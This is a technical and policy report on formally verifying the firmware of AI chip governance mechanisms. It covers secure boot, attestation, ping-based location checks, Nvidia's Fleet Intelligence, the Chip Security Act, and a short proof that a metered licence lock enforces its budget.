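# Formally verifying the firmware of AI chip governance mechanisms

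## What chip-governance firmware does and what a proof about it means

AI chips, or accelerators, are the processors on which companies train and run large AI models. A handful of firms design and make them, and training a leading model takes tens of thousands at once, so chips are one of the few parts of AI development that a government can count and withhold. Export controls already restrict who may buy the most powerful ones. Governments and researchers have also proposed hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in a chip or its firmware that check or enforce rules about how or where the owner uses the chip. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its hardware.

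Most of these mechanisms are firmware or depend on it, and firmware has bugs. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by machine, that a program or design meets a written specification under stated assumptions. It can rule out whole classes of bugs. If the chip's owner wants the mechanism to fail, how much this helps depends on what the firmware has to do, how the chip starts, and exactly what the proof establishes.

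### Three functions

Location verification would let an owner show that a chip has not ended up in a country or company barred from having it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that smugglers have diverted AI chips to controlled countries on a large scale. In the usual proposal, the chip signs a reply to servers at known sites, which time the reply to estimate the chip's distance. The firmware must keep the owner from reading the signing key, because anyone who copied the key onto another chip could answer from somewhere else. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) grades twenty governance mechanisms by engineering readiness and rates the software version of location verification as near-term. A version with strong tamper resistance still needs research.

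Usage metering counts the work a chip does, in clock cycles, arithmetic operations or data moved, and reports the total under the chip's signature. Some laws already depend on such totals. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses systemic risk. Regulators have only the developers' own figures. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, already contains counters for operations and memory accesses, but its designers built them for debugging. Ansari points out that firmware interfaces expose these counters. A governance meter would have to resist tampering by an owner who wants a low total, and keep its count when the owner cuts the power.

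Licence-locked operation, which O'Gara and colleagues call offline licensing, makes a chip work only while it holds a valid licence, a small signed file that permits a set amount of computation. Once the chip has used up that amount, it shuts down or slows until a new licence arrives. Ansari describes a design from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip falls back to 1% of its performance. Intel already sells processors whose extra features unlock in a similar way. For a licence lock, the firmware has to check the licence, meter the work and throttle the chip, and a flaw in any of these lets the owner bypass all three. Unlike location checks and meters, which produce evidence that somebody else must act on, a licence lock enforces the limit itself.

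### From power-on to a signed report

All three functions depend on the chip's start-up sequence. Nvidia does not publish a full account of the H100's start-up sequence, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) pieced it together in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting traffic between the driver and the chip and comparing it with patents, open driver code and a forum post by an Nvidia engineer. Besides its arithmetic units, the chip has several small processors that run their own firmware.

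One of these, the Foundation Security Processor, starts by executing its boot ROM, the first code a chip runs, which is fixed at manufacture and cannot be patched. The boot ROM checks the digital signature on the processor's main firmware before running it. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given file, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The driver on the host computer then sends the security processor the firmware for another small processor, which manages the GPU's resources. The security processor verifies the signature on the first part of that firmware, which then loads and verifies the rest. A start-up process in which each stage runs the next only if its signature is valid is called secure boot. It has to start from a root of trust, a small block of hardware and firmware that nothing else has checked and whose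 correctness every later security check assumes. In the H100, the root of trust includes the boot ROM and a secret that Nvidia burns into the silicon.

A firmware signature stays valid after someone finds a flaw in the signed code, so an owner could load an old, flawed version and secure boot would accept it. Rollback means returning a device to an older firmware version or stored state to undo a restriction or reuse an old flaw. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains that chips with rollback protection run only firmware whose version number exceeds a value held in secure memory.

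Secure boot controls what runs but gives an outsider no evidence of it. Measured boot provides that evidence. As each piece of firmware loads, the chip computes and stores a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. The chip reports these measurements and signs the report with a key that it derives during boot from its burned-in secret and the firmware measurements. The H100's report has room for 64 measurements. The signed report is an attestation, a statement by a chip about its identity and the firmware it is running, which a remote party checks. According to Gu and colleagues, the checking party follows a chain of certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate, asks an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia supplies.

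If everything matches, the checker knows that a genuine chip started with the expected firmware. Confidence that the firmware behaves correctly has to come from elsewhere, because a flawed image signed by Nvidia passes attestation just as a sound one does. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), which covers the generation after the H100, defines attestation as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. An attacker who exploits a bug an hour later therefore leaves the measurement unchanged.

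### A proof about one boot stage

One example is a boot stage whose only duty is never to run an image that fails its signature check. The program copies the image from flash storage into memory, checks the signature, and then either jumps to the image or halts. A tester can feed it corrupted images and watch it halt, but can try almost none of the 2^8,388,608 possible one-megabyte images, while a proof covers all of them.

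The specification, the precise statement of what the system must and must not do, takes more care than the English sentence suggests. One candidate is "the program jumps only after the check has succeeded". Now suppose the program checks the image in flash and then reads it from flash a second time in order to run it. An owner who swaps the contents between the two reads gets unsigned code running, and the candidate rule still holds. A better rule refers to the bytes that the processor actually executes:

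$$\text{for every run and every image } m:\quad \text{Executes}(m) \Rightarrow \text{ValidSignature}(m)$$

The double-reading program violates this rule, and any attempt at a proof would fail at the second read. But the rule still allows an old signed image with a known vulnerability, and a boot stage that always halts also satisfies it.

Engineers can show that such a rule holds in several ways, which give different guarantees. Model checking builds a finite model of the program and checks every state the model can reach. If no state breaks the rule, the rule holds for the whole model, over runs of any length. If a state does break it, the tool prints the steps that lead there. Engineers usually simplify the model to keep the number of states manageable, so the result applies to the real code only as far as the simplified model matches the code's behavior.

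In an interactive proof, a person writes the argument in a proof assistant, a program that accepts a step only if it follows by the rules of logic. The proof can cover firmware images of any length and any number of restarts, and it can apply to the source code or even the machine code. Writing one takes a lot of skilled labour.

Bounded checking runs largely unattended, often on the real source code. It covers every possible input, but only to a chosen depth, such as twenty passes through each loop, so it misses a flaw that takes twenty-one passes to appear. Boot code sometimes has fixed sizes everywhere. The tool can then also show that no run goes past the bound, which makes the result as complete as an unbounded proof of the same rule.

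Some firmware in commercial AI chips may already be formally verified. Petrie and Aarne write that the security logic on Nvidia's small processors "appears to be formally verified", citing a paper from AdaCore, a company that sells verification tools. Nvidia keeps most of that firmware closed, so outsiders cannot rerun the proofs. O'Gara and colleagues think it is probably infeasible to prove every component of a governance mechanism correct under every relevant condition, and they suggest focusing on the parts most critical to security.

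### Five layers of assumptions

Whatever the technique, the result has the same form. Code *C* meets specification *S* if assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ hold:

$$A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n \;\Rightarrow\; (C \text{ meets } S)$$

If one of a proof's assumptions is false for a real chip, the theorem is still correct mathematics, but it doesn't apply to that chip. An attacker trying to get past a verified boot stage is therefore better off looking for a false assumption than for an error in the proof, and a single false assumption may be enough to get past it.

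That list describes much of the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold, including the parts no proof covers. For chip firmware, it has five layers, shown here for the boot stage described above.

| Layer | What has to be true | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The written rule captures what the regulator wanted | The rule allows an old signed image with a known hole |
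| Code | The proof covers all the code that can affect the outcome | An unverified routine overwrites the image after the check |
| Compiler and hardware model | The machine code matches the source, and the processor behaves as the model describes | The model omits timing, and a secret leaks through it |
| Physical chip | The circuits work as designed, whatever the owner does to them | A voltage pulse makes the processor skip the check |
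| Keys and supply chain | Only the right party can sign, and the factory built the intended design | A thief signs his own firmware, or a foundry adds a backdoor |

Most of the attacks that Petrie and Aarne expect on a governance mechanism clearly belong to one layer. Buffer overflows belong to the code layer. Misspecification, where the rules wrongly classify a workload as permitted, belongs to the specification. Resetting a counter with laboratory tools attacks the physical chip, while design backdoors and stolen authorisation keys belong to the last layer. An owner could also secretly bridge two clusters of chips that should be separate. This attack is harder to classify because every chip may be following its own rule, so the fault is probably best attributed to a specification that described single chips when the policy was about clusters. None of the attacks they list directly targets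 the compiler and hardware model, but O'Gara and colleagues give the examples of Spectre and Meltdown, processor attacks that exploited leaks between one level of abstraction and the next.

The proof mainly covers the code layer, and with extra effort it can also cover the compiler. The other layers require other kinds of evidence, such as expert review of the specification, laboratory attacks on sample chips, and audits of the people who hold the keys.

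### The owner as attacker

Nvidia designed the H100's attestation for confidential computing, in which a customer runs private work on a rented machine without trusting its operator. This relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe from the operator. Gu and colleagues describe a fairly harsh threat model, in which the attacker controls the host computer, rewrites the GPU's firmware and pulls the card out of its slot. They exclude sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the connections inside, because they consider these difficult and likely to destroy the silicon.

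That exclusion is sensible for a cloud customer but much less so for a regulator. O'Gara and colleagues write that with governance mechanisms, "the users themselves could be attackers". The owner, who may be a state, can keep the chip in a laboratory for as long as he likes, and if he has bought ten thousand, he can ruin a few. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that existing chips were probably not secure enough against such an owner, since they did not appear to have been tested extremely rigorously.

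Someone with physical possession of a chip can make verified firmware fail through fault injection, which means disturbing the chip's voltage, clock or other physical conditions so that it computes wrongly at a chosen moment. According to Petrie and Aarne, the most common physical attack on secure boot is to replace the firmware and then apply a voltage glitch at the exact time the chip checks the signature. On a chip without protection, the check can pass when it should fail. The chip then runs unsigned firmware, even though the boot stage's code and the theorem about it are still correct.

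Designers can make the program repeat the check and compare the answers, then verify this version against a model in which faults occur. This helps, but the proof then depends on another assumption, such as that the attacker causes only one fault per boot.

The attacks a mechanism must withstand depend on who owns the chip, and Ansari sorts owners into three tiers. Commercial firms trying to avoid licence costs or reporting duties will mostly use logical attacks, which means modifying firmware where secure boot is weak, disguising workloads or exploiting flaws in the licence check. Well-resourced groups outside government can also use voltage glitches and infer secret keys from a chip's power consumption, though only on selected chips. States have failure-analysis laboratories that can strip a chip down, probe its wires and edit its circuits with an ion beam.

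Ansari argues that tamper resistance need not be perfect against any of them. For the first two tiers, it has to make evasion cost more than compliance, and for states it has to make evasion detectable. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs of diversion but cannot physically stop a government. The argument depends on scale, because even a rich state could not plausibly edit thousands of chips one by one. On this view, a backdoor inserted during design or manufacturing is more dangerous because it spreads through a whole production run.

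The point about scale holds for circuit editing but is weaker for firmware. An attacker who opens one chip, reads out its boot ROM and finds a bug can exploit it on every chip with the same ROM, and nobody can patch it. Petrie and Aarne imagine a state assigning thousands of experts to find such bugs and then exploiting them across its entire stock of chips. If formal verification is especially useful against a state, it is probably against bugs like these, because they are easy to reuse and a proof can rule them out.

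### Preventing evasion and detecting it

Scher and Thiergart set a stricter standard, for agreements between countries such as the United States and China. They want readers to test each mechanism against the most capable state operations, with physical access to the chips and possibly billions of dollars to spend on subversion. They say mechanisms should aim to make violations several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than a hundred times as long. Weaker measures can still be useful in combination.

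Like Ansari, Scher and Thiergart are mainly concerned with catching covert violations, and they leave the response to a violation out of their scope. But they require more of the mechanism. If a state broke a chip and the chip showed clear evidence of it, the chip would meet Ansari's standard for states. It would meet Scher and Thiergart's only if breaking it had also cost the state a great deal.

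For detection, Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient. Such an enclosure shows an inspector that somebody has been inside, though it does not stop them, and it only has to ensure that tampering with a large number of chips could not go unnoticed. Prevention needs a tamper response, which permanently disables the chip before the attacker can bypass the rule or extract the chip's keys. Which of the two is needed depends on whether the owner minds being caught. The risk of leaving evidence deters a state that wants to stay in a treaty while cheating on it, but not one that has openly left, so a licence lock meant to bind the latter has to withstand attack without relying on deterrence.

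A tamper-evident seal also only shows that somebody opened the box, so it can't reveal an attack that sends the firmware a malformed message through its ordinary port. A regulator who is content to detect tampering rather than prevent it therefore still needs the firmware to be correct, or another way to notice that it has failed.

Most treaty proposals include other ways to verify compliance. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, of which seven call for on-site inspectors, four for on-chip verification mechanisms, and three for firmware-based licensing. The regime Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient combines on-chip mechanisms with cameras, outside measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared workloads. If doubts remain, the fallback is to cut power to the whole building. Such a regime relies a good deal less on the firmware,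 as long as inspectors still have access to the site.

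## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence: verifying where a chip is

Location verification is the closest of the three functions to everyday use. Nvidia runs a free service called Fleet Intelligence that monitors customers' data-centre chips and can report where they are. On 30 November 2026 it announced that AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use it. Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require some check on the location of exported chips. How much a proof about the firmware would add depends on how the check works.

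### Timing a signed reply

The method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), outlines it in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In full, it goes like this:

1. A landmark server, at a site the verifier knows and trusts, generates a fresh random number, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
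2. The chip signs the number with its device key, which no other chip has, and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip.

The signal has gone out and come back, so the chip's distance *d* from the server satisfies

$$d \le \frac{v \times \text{RTT}}{2}$$

where RTT is the round-trip time and *v* is the speed of the signal. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in ordinary optical fibre and about 300 km per millisecond in air. A round trip of 8 ms therefore puts the chip at most 800 km away at fibre speed, or 1,200 km at light speed. The smaller figure is safe only if the owner has nothing faster than ordinary fibre. Trading firms already send prices over microwave links at close to light speed, and a state could presumably build such a link too, so against a state the figure to use is 1,200 km.

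Those 8 ms include the time the chip takes to sign, but a safe bound on distance assumes that signing takes no time, because zero is the only processing time an owner certainly can't beat. Suppose laboratory tests show that the chip takes 2 ms to sign. If the server subtracts this, it concludes from the remaining 6 ms that the chip is within 600 km at fibre speed. But if the owner has found a way to make the chip sign in half a millisecond, the signal may have travelled for 7.5 ms and the chip may be 750 km away. Such a speedup is plausible because ECDSA, a common signature scheme, lets the signer do most of the slow arithmetic before the message arrives. The drawback of assuming zero is that chips that sign at normal speed look farther away than they are.

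An owner who delays the reply can make the chip look farther away but not nearer, because the chip has to sign a number that doesn't exist until the server generates it, so it can't start early. A chip in Shenzhen therefore can't pass for one in Kuala Lumpur as long as its key stays inside it. Network congestion also makes a chip look farther away, so the server should send many challenges and keep the shortest time. A slow reply could come from a chip that is near or far, so the regulator has to decide in advance what to do about chips that never reply quickly.

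The reply time needed to rule out a country depends on the landmark's distance from that country's border. No part of mainland China lies within 1,200 km of Singapore, so a reply to a landmark there within 8 ms rules out mainland China. Hanoi is only about 135 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need the reply within about 0.9 ms, including signing time. If signing alone takes longer than that, the Hanoi landmark can't rule out mainland China for any chip, however close the chip is.

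Transformer reports that IAPS estimates the firmware update might cost under a million dollars and the system would need 100 to 500 landmarks. At roughly $25,000 a year each, the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. A demonstration on H100 chips used rented Google cloud servers as landmarks, which might be cheaper.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a later assessment from CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, is more guarded. It compares timed pings with other ways of locating a chip, including inventory tools and physical, video and mail-in inspections. It favours pings, with physical inspections to follow up leads, and calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". It predicts that the system would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also argues that the system's shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention.

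### What the firmware has to guarantee

The firmware only receives a number and signs it. The server measures the time, so the firmware doesn't have to do that or work out where it is. Such a simple task is a good candidate for a proof, but the formula bounds the distance to whatever holds the key, which is the chip only if three things are true.

First, the key has to stay secret, or a laptop in Kuala Lumpur could respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Engineers could prove that no sequence of software requests makes the firmware reveal the key. The proof would have to cover the signing routine and all other code that can reach the key. To rule out leaks through timing, it would also need an accurate model of the hardware. It could not rule out someone reading the key out of the silicon, and researchers have extracted attestation keys from Intel's server processors by physical means. The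 proof also would not protect any copy of a secret that the manufacturer keeps, and Nvidia suffered a large theft of internal data in 2022.

The reply also has to be fresh, which means that the signature must cover the server's entire random number. If a flawed message format kept only 16 bits of it, there would be just 65,536 possible challenges. The owner could send all of them to a smuggled chip in advance, store the replies on a computer next to the landmark, and answer instantly. This is one of the few ways to make a chip look nearer than it is. A proof of the code can rule out this flaw if the specification requires the signature to cover every bit. Whether the number is unpredictable depends on the landmark server.

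Finally, the key has to belong to the right chip. A proof can show that the firmware derives its signing key only from the secret the factory burned into the silicon, not from anything the owner can replace. It can't show that the factory gave every chip a different secret, or that the register correctly matches keys to shipments.

This binding gets harder as the product grows from a chip to a rack. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 combines dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switch chips into one system. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, described its attestation at a conference in June. They said the industry still has to solve several problems, including how to bind separate components together to prevent relay and substitution attacks. In a relay attack, a component forwards the challenge to another component elsewhere. In a substitution attack, the owner swaps a component for a different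 one. A proof about a single chip's firmware covers neither attack, because every chip involved may meet its own specification, so the proof would need a specification that describes the whole rack.

### What runs on the host and what runs on the GPU

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026, mainly as a tool for spotting overheating, faults and idle machines. Its parts run in three places.

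| Part | Where it runs | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The host server | Collects data on the machine, asks the GPU for signed evidence, and uploads both | The owner, who can read and change the source |
| GPU firmware | The GPU | Measures the chip's firmware and configuration and signs the result | Nvidia, which keeps most of the source closed |
| Attestation service | Nvidia's cloud | Compares the evidence with reference values and returns a pass or fail | Nvidia |

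Nvidia describes the agent as read-only and says it released the source so that customers could audit it. Customers can check what the agent collects, and a proof that it never alters the host would reassure them further. Such a proof would be of very little use to a regulator, because the owner has full control of the host and can run a modified agent, or a different program that sends invented data in the same format. If the owner does this, the regulator can trust only data that the GPU has signed.

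Fleet Intelligence supports three generations of chips, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but offers attestation only on the last two. The H100, a Hopper chip, can sign attestation reports for confidential computing, as Gu and colleagues traced in detail. But because Fleet Intelligence doesn't use this ability, it has to rely on data from H100s that the host could forge. Vendors sell H100s openly at a market in Shenzhen, according to a New York Times report that Transformer cites.

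Nvidia's technical post does not explain how the service estimates location, but *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* reports an outline that an Nvidia official gave in December 2025. According to the official, the software uses the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers and is about as accurate as other internet-based location services. The Decoder reports that it doesn't use GPS. According to Transformer, GPS is easy to spoof and doesn't reach inside data centres.

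This doesn't say whether the message that Nvidia times is the same one that the GPU signs, which is the most important detail. If the service times the agent's connection and collects the GPU's evidence separately, an owner can run the agent on a server in Malaysia and forward its requests for evidence to a GPU in China. Attestation passes because the GPU is genuine, and the timing check passes because the server is in Malaysia. Verifying the GPU's firmware would not help, because the attack works even when the firmware is correct. The attack fails if Nvidia's service times the GPU's signed reply. Nvidia's post describes integrity checks that run daily or on demand, with the evidence passing through the agent to the attestation service. That sounds more like a routine firmware check than a timed challenge, though it doesn't settle the question.

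Nvidia also runs the landmark and reporting servers. CSET recommends giving them to an independent operator certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Its concern is a conflict of interest, since a company that sells chips may not want to find that its customers have smuggled them.

### SPARK and the closed firmware

A proof is useful to a regulator only if it is about the code on the GPU, and Nvidia has done more toward such proofs than most chip companies. In 2019 AdaCore, which makes verification tools, announced that Nvidia would rewrite some of its security-critical firmware from C into Ada and SPARK.

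SPARK is a restricted version of the Ada programming language, designed for formal proof. The programmer gives a routine a contract, which states what must be true when the routine starts and what will be true when it finishes. A tool turns the code and contracts into logical formulas and sends them to automatic solvers. Unlike a result from bounded checking, the resulting proof holds for any number of passes through a loop. However, the programmer often has to supply, for each loop, a statement that remains true on every pass, which can take some ingenuity to find.

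A SPARK project can stop at different levels. At a fairly cheap one, the tool shows that no input causes a run-time error such as writing past the end of a buffer. That alone removes a class of bugs that attackers have exploited for decades. At a more demanding level, the contracts state what each routine is for. For the location reply, the contract might be

$$\text{reply} = \text{Sign}(K,\ \text{ID} \,\|\, n)$$

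where *K* is the device key, ID is the chip's identity, *n* is the full random number from the request, and the bars mean that one is appended to the other. A routine that keeps only 16 bits of *n* would pass at the cheaper level, because nothing crashes, and fail at this one. SPARK can also check declarations about which outputs depend on which inputs. That could show, for example, that the contents of an error log never depend on *K*.

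People use "formally verified" for both levels, so a regulator can't tell from the phrase alone which bugs are gone. Nvidia's post on Fleet Intelligence doesn't mention formal methods. To check a claim about the location code, an outsider would need the source, the contracts, the proof results and a way to confirm that the code in the proof is the code on the chip. Attestation helps with the last step, but someone still has to build the firmware from the source and check that its fingerprint matches the one the chip reports. The Commerce Department could perhaps arrange all this privately with Nvidia, but a foreign government that doubts both of them could not.

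### Which chips have to report

The 30 November requirement applies to neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that neoclouds outside the United States will have to use the service to verify the location and identity of their products for export compliance. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes it as covering only "some" overseas providers. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customer sites after delivery.

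TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia's announcement gave neither a start date nor the exact method of checking location in audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia stated no penalty for companies that don't comply. Earlier in November, Nvidia had reportedly begun requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to enrol if they wanted official partner status. Even then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

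Nvidia says the service currently covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which is equivalent to a few large training clusters. When the service was still voluntary, Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to join. Making it compulsory removes that option for neoclouds that want to keep buying from Nvidia. It does less about the shell companies that Grunewald describes, which import chips legally into a third country, send them on to China and then disappear. These companies would never run the agent honestly, but comparing a list of every chip sold with a list of every chip that reports could expose them.

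It is hard to tell why a chip isn't reporting, however. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that chips often stay in boxes at data centres for weeks or months before anyone sets them up. A boxed chip can't answer a challenge, so for months a smuggled chip that doesn't report can look the same as one in storage. Inspectors can open the boxes if the customer lets them. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, Huang said that Megaspeed, a customer under investigation for suspected diversion, had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections. Nvidia then stopped selling to it. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

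Signed replies can expose a deception that inspections can miss. US prosecutors have accused people associated with the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. According to Tom's Hardware, the alleged scheme used dummy server shells, and the real machines went onward after the inspections. An empty shell can fool an inspector, but it has no device key and can't sign a reply. This supports CSET's combination of pings and visits, whether or not anyone has verified the firmware.

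### The Chip Security Act

The bill was stricter when it was introduced in May 2025. That version, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips carry mechanisms "that implement location verification" before export. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up in March 2026 extended the deadline to one year and made location verification one option among several. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text alongside the earlier deadlines.

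Press accounts disagree on how the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on 26 March. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives the result as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote, which would have no count. The committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), and the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), confirm that the bill advanced that day but do not record how members voted.

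In June the bill's House sponsor offered a version of it as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, lists four kinds of acceptable mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site
- periodic attestations, which here means statements by a US-headquartered or otherwise reliable company that it can account for all the chips
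- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server, using "secure software- or firmware-enabled mechanisms"
- anything else that the Secretary of Commerce finds can demonstrate, with significant confidence, that nobody has diverted the chip

The amendment doesn't define "secure" or mention formal verification. It also explicitly doesn't direct the Secretary to mandate a location mechanism that requires physical changes to hardware. Avoiding such changes makes the mechanism cheaper and quicker to introduce, but the new firmware would have to rely on the chip's existing boot ROM and key storage, including any flaws in them.

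One part of Huizenga's text would require the sort of evidence needed to assess firmware. Two years after enactment, and then annually for three years, the Secretary would examine how susceptible possible improvements are to tampering, whether they could introduce new vulnerabilities, and what it would cost to defeat them "at-scale". Scale matters for firmware because its bugs are easy to reuse. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill as a whole to require ten additional full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. Their duties would include writing regulations, processing licences and identifying unlicensed exporters, so few of them may be free to follow up suspicious pings.

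The industry's main technical objection has weakened this autumn. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster acknowledged that the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But less than three weeks later the company was requiring neoclouds to use its own tracking tool.

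As of 4 December 2026, the Act is not law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, cites unnamed sources who say the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach it to the final defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law. The version Eastland describes would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring. If the department accepts inventory monitoring alone, an exporter could comply without new firmware.

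### The backdoor dispute

Chinese authorities raised questions about the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025, probably in part because of the tracking bill, according to Transformer. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors (hidden ways into a device) or kill switches (means of disabling it remotely), and argued that both were bad ideas. It later took a consistent position on Fleet Intelligence, which it describes as a monitoring tool that cannot turn off a GPU.

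Nvidia has a good case on the narrow question. A chip that signs a random number doesn't need a command that could disable it, and the landmark server learns how far away the chip might be without seeing the data it is processing. Reuters' *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) reports that software experts agreed Nvidia could add location verification without compromising its chips' security. Huizenga's amendment states that it doesn't direct the Secretary to require a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area, but it doesn't forbid either one.

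A Chinese buyer probably worries more broadly that some other code on the chip obeys a command he doesn't know about. A proof that the location routine only signs challenges would not rule that out. He would need a proof about all the firmware that can stop the chip and some assurance about the silicon, and he would need to be able to check both himself. Even then, the proof would cover only one firmware version, and Nvidia can sign another. The open-source agent helps only on the host, which the buyer already controls.

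Nvidia could publish the GPU firmware to reassure him. Publishing it would also help a state's engineers search the location code for bugs, although they can already study the compiled firmware if they can extract it from a chip. Publication would help them less if fewer bugs remain, so it is a smaller risk for code with a strong proof.

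## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees: metering computation and locking chips to a licence

A location check can reveal that a chip has gone missing, but somebody still has to find it. A licence lock would make the missing chip stop working. The lock depends on metering the chip's computation, so designers usually treat the two together. The most ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), would meter whole clusters of chips and let several governments set the rules. All these designs rely on a licence check that is only a few lines long, and a proof that it is correct fits on a page.

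### Offline licensing

In January 2024 RAND and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published reports proposing offline licensing for AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that a permission that expires is the only reliable way to switch off a chip, because the owner can block any stop signal.

The January reports surveyed several mechanisms, while Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a minimal version of metering and licence locking. Each of his licences names one chip, carries a number and sets an allowance in clock cycles. His example allows 10^15 cycles, about a week's use for a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. He chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long the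 chip has been in use.

After secure boot, the firmware looks for a licence in the chip's memory and checks its signature against the regulator's public key in the firmware image. If the licence is valid and unused, the firmware records its number, adds the licence's computing allowance to a meter and lets the chip work until the meter reaches zero. Petrie estimates that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. Judging by Nvidia's public documents, the H100 probably already has the hardware this needs. Owners of existing chips would have to install the update, and Petrie suggests making that a condition of buying more chips or keeping the warranty.

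Representative Bill Foster has proposed a simpler lock that would stop a chip from booting without a valid licence. This needs no meter, so there is less firmware to verify. But because the licence is checked only at boot, an owner whose licence is about to expire could leave the chip switched on and keep using it.

### Proving a licence lock correct

Here is a version of the metered lock that is simple enough to prove by hand. The chip stores *n*, the number of the last licence it accepted, and *b*, the operations it has left. Both start at zero, and the chip follows two rules:

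- It accepts a licence with number *k* and budget *B* only if the signature is valid, the licence names this chip, and *k* > *n*. It then sets *n* = *k* and *b* = *B*.
- It executes an operation only if *b* > 0, and lowers *b* by one each time.

(Petrie's design adds the new allowance to whatever is left. This one replaces it, so an owner who loads a licence early loses the remainder.)

The regulator wants to be sure that *E*, the number of operations the chip has executed, never exceeds *I*, the sum of all the budgets issued to that chip. A proof by induction shows that a statement is true at the start and that no step can make it false. The statement *E* ≤ *I* is too weak for this on its own, because it leaves open how large *b* might be. The proof needs a stronger statement that mentions *b*, and finding one is often the hard part. Let *A* be the sum of the budgets in all the licences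 the chip has accepted. Then the following is always true:

$$E + b \le A$$

At the start, all three are zero. When the chip executes an operation, *E* rises by one and *b* falls by one, so the left side doesn't change. When the chip accepts a licence, *b* becomes *B* and the right side becomes *A* + *B*. Since *b* was not negative before, *E* was at most *A*, so *E* + *B* is at most *A* + *B*. If a power cut wipes *b*, the left side cannot rise. A rejected licence changes nothing.

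So *E* never exceeds *A*, and all that remains is to show that *A* never exceeds *I*. Every licence the chip accepts has a higher number than the one before, so it never accepts the same licence twice. A valid signature means that the regulator issued the licence, and the chip has checked that the licence is its own. Therefore

$$E \le A \le I$$

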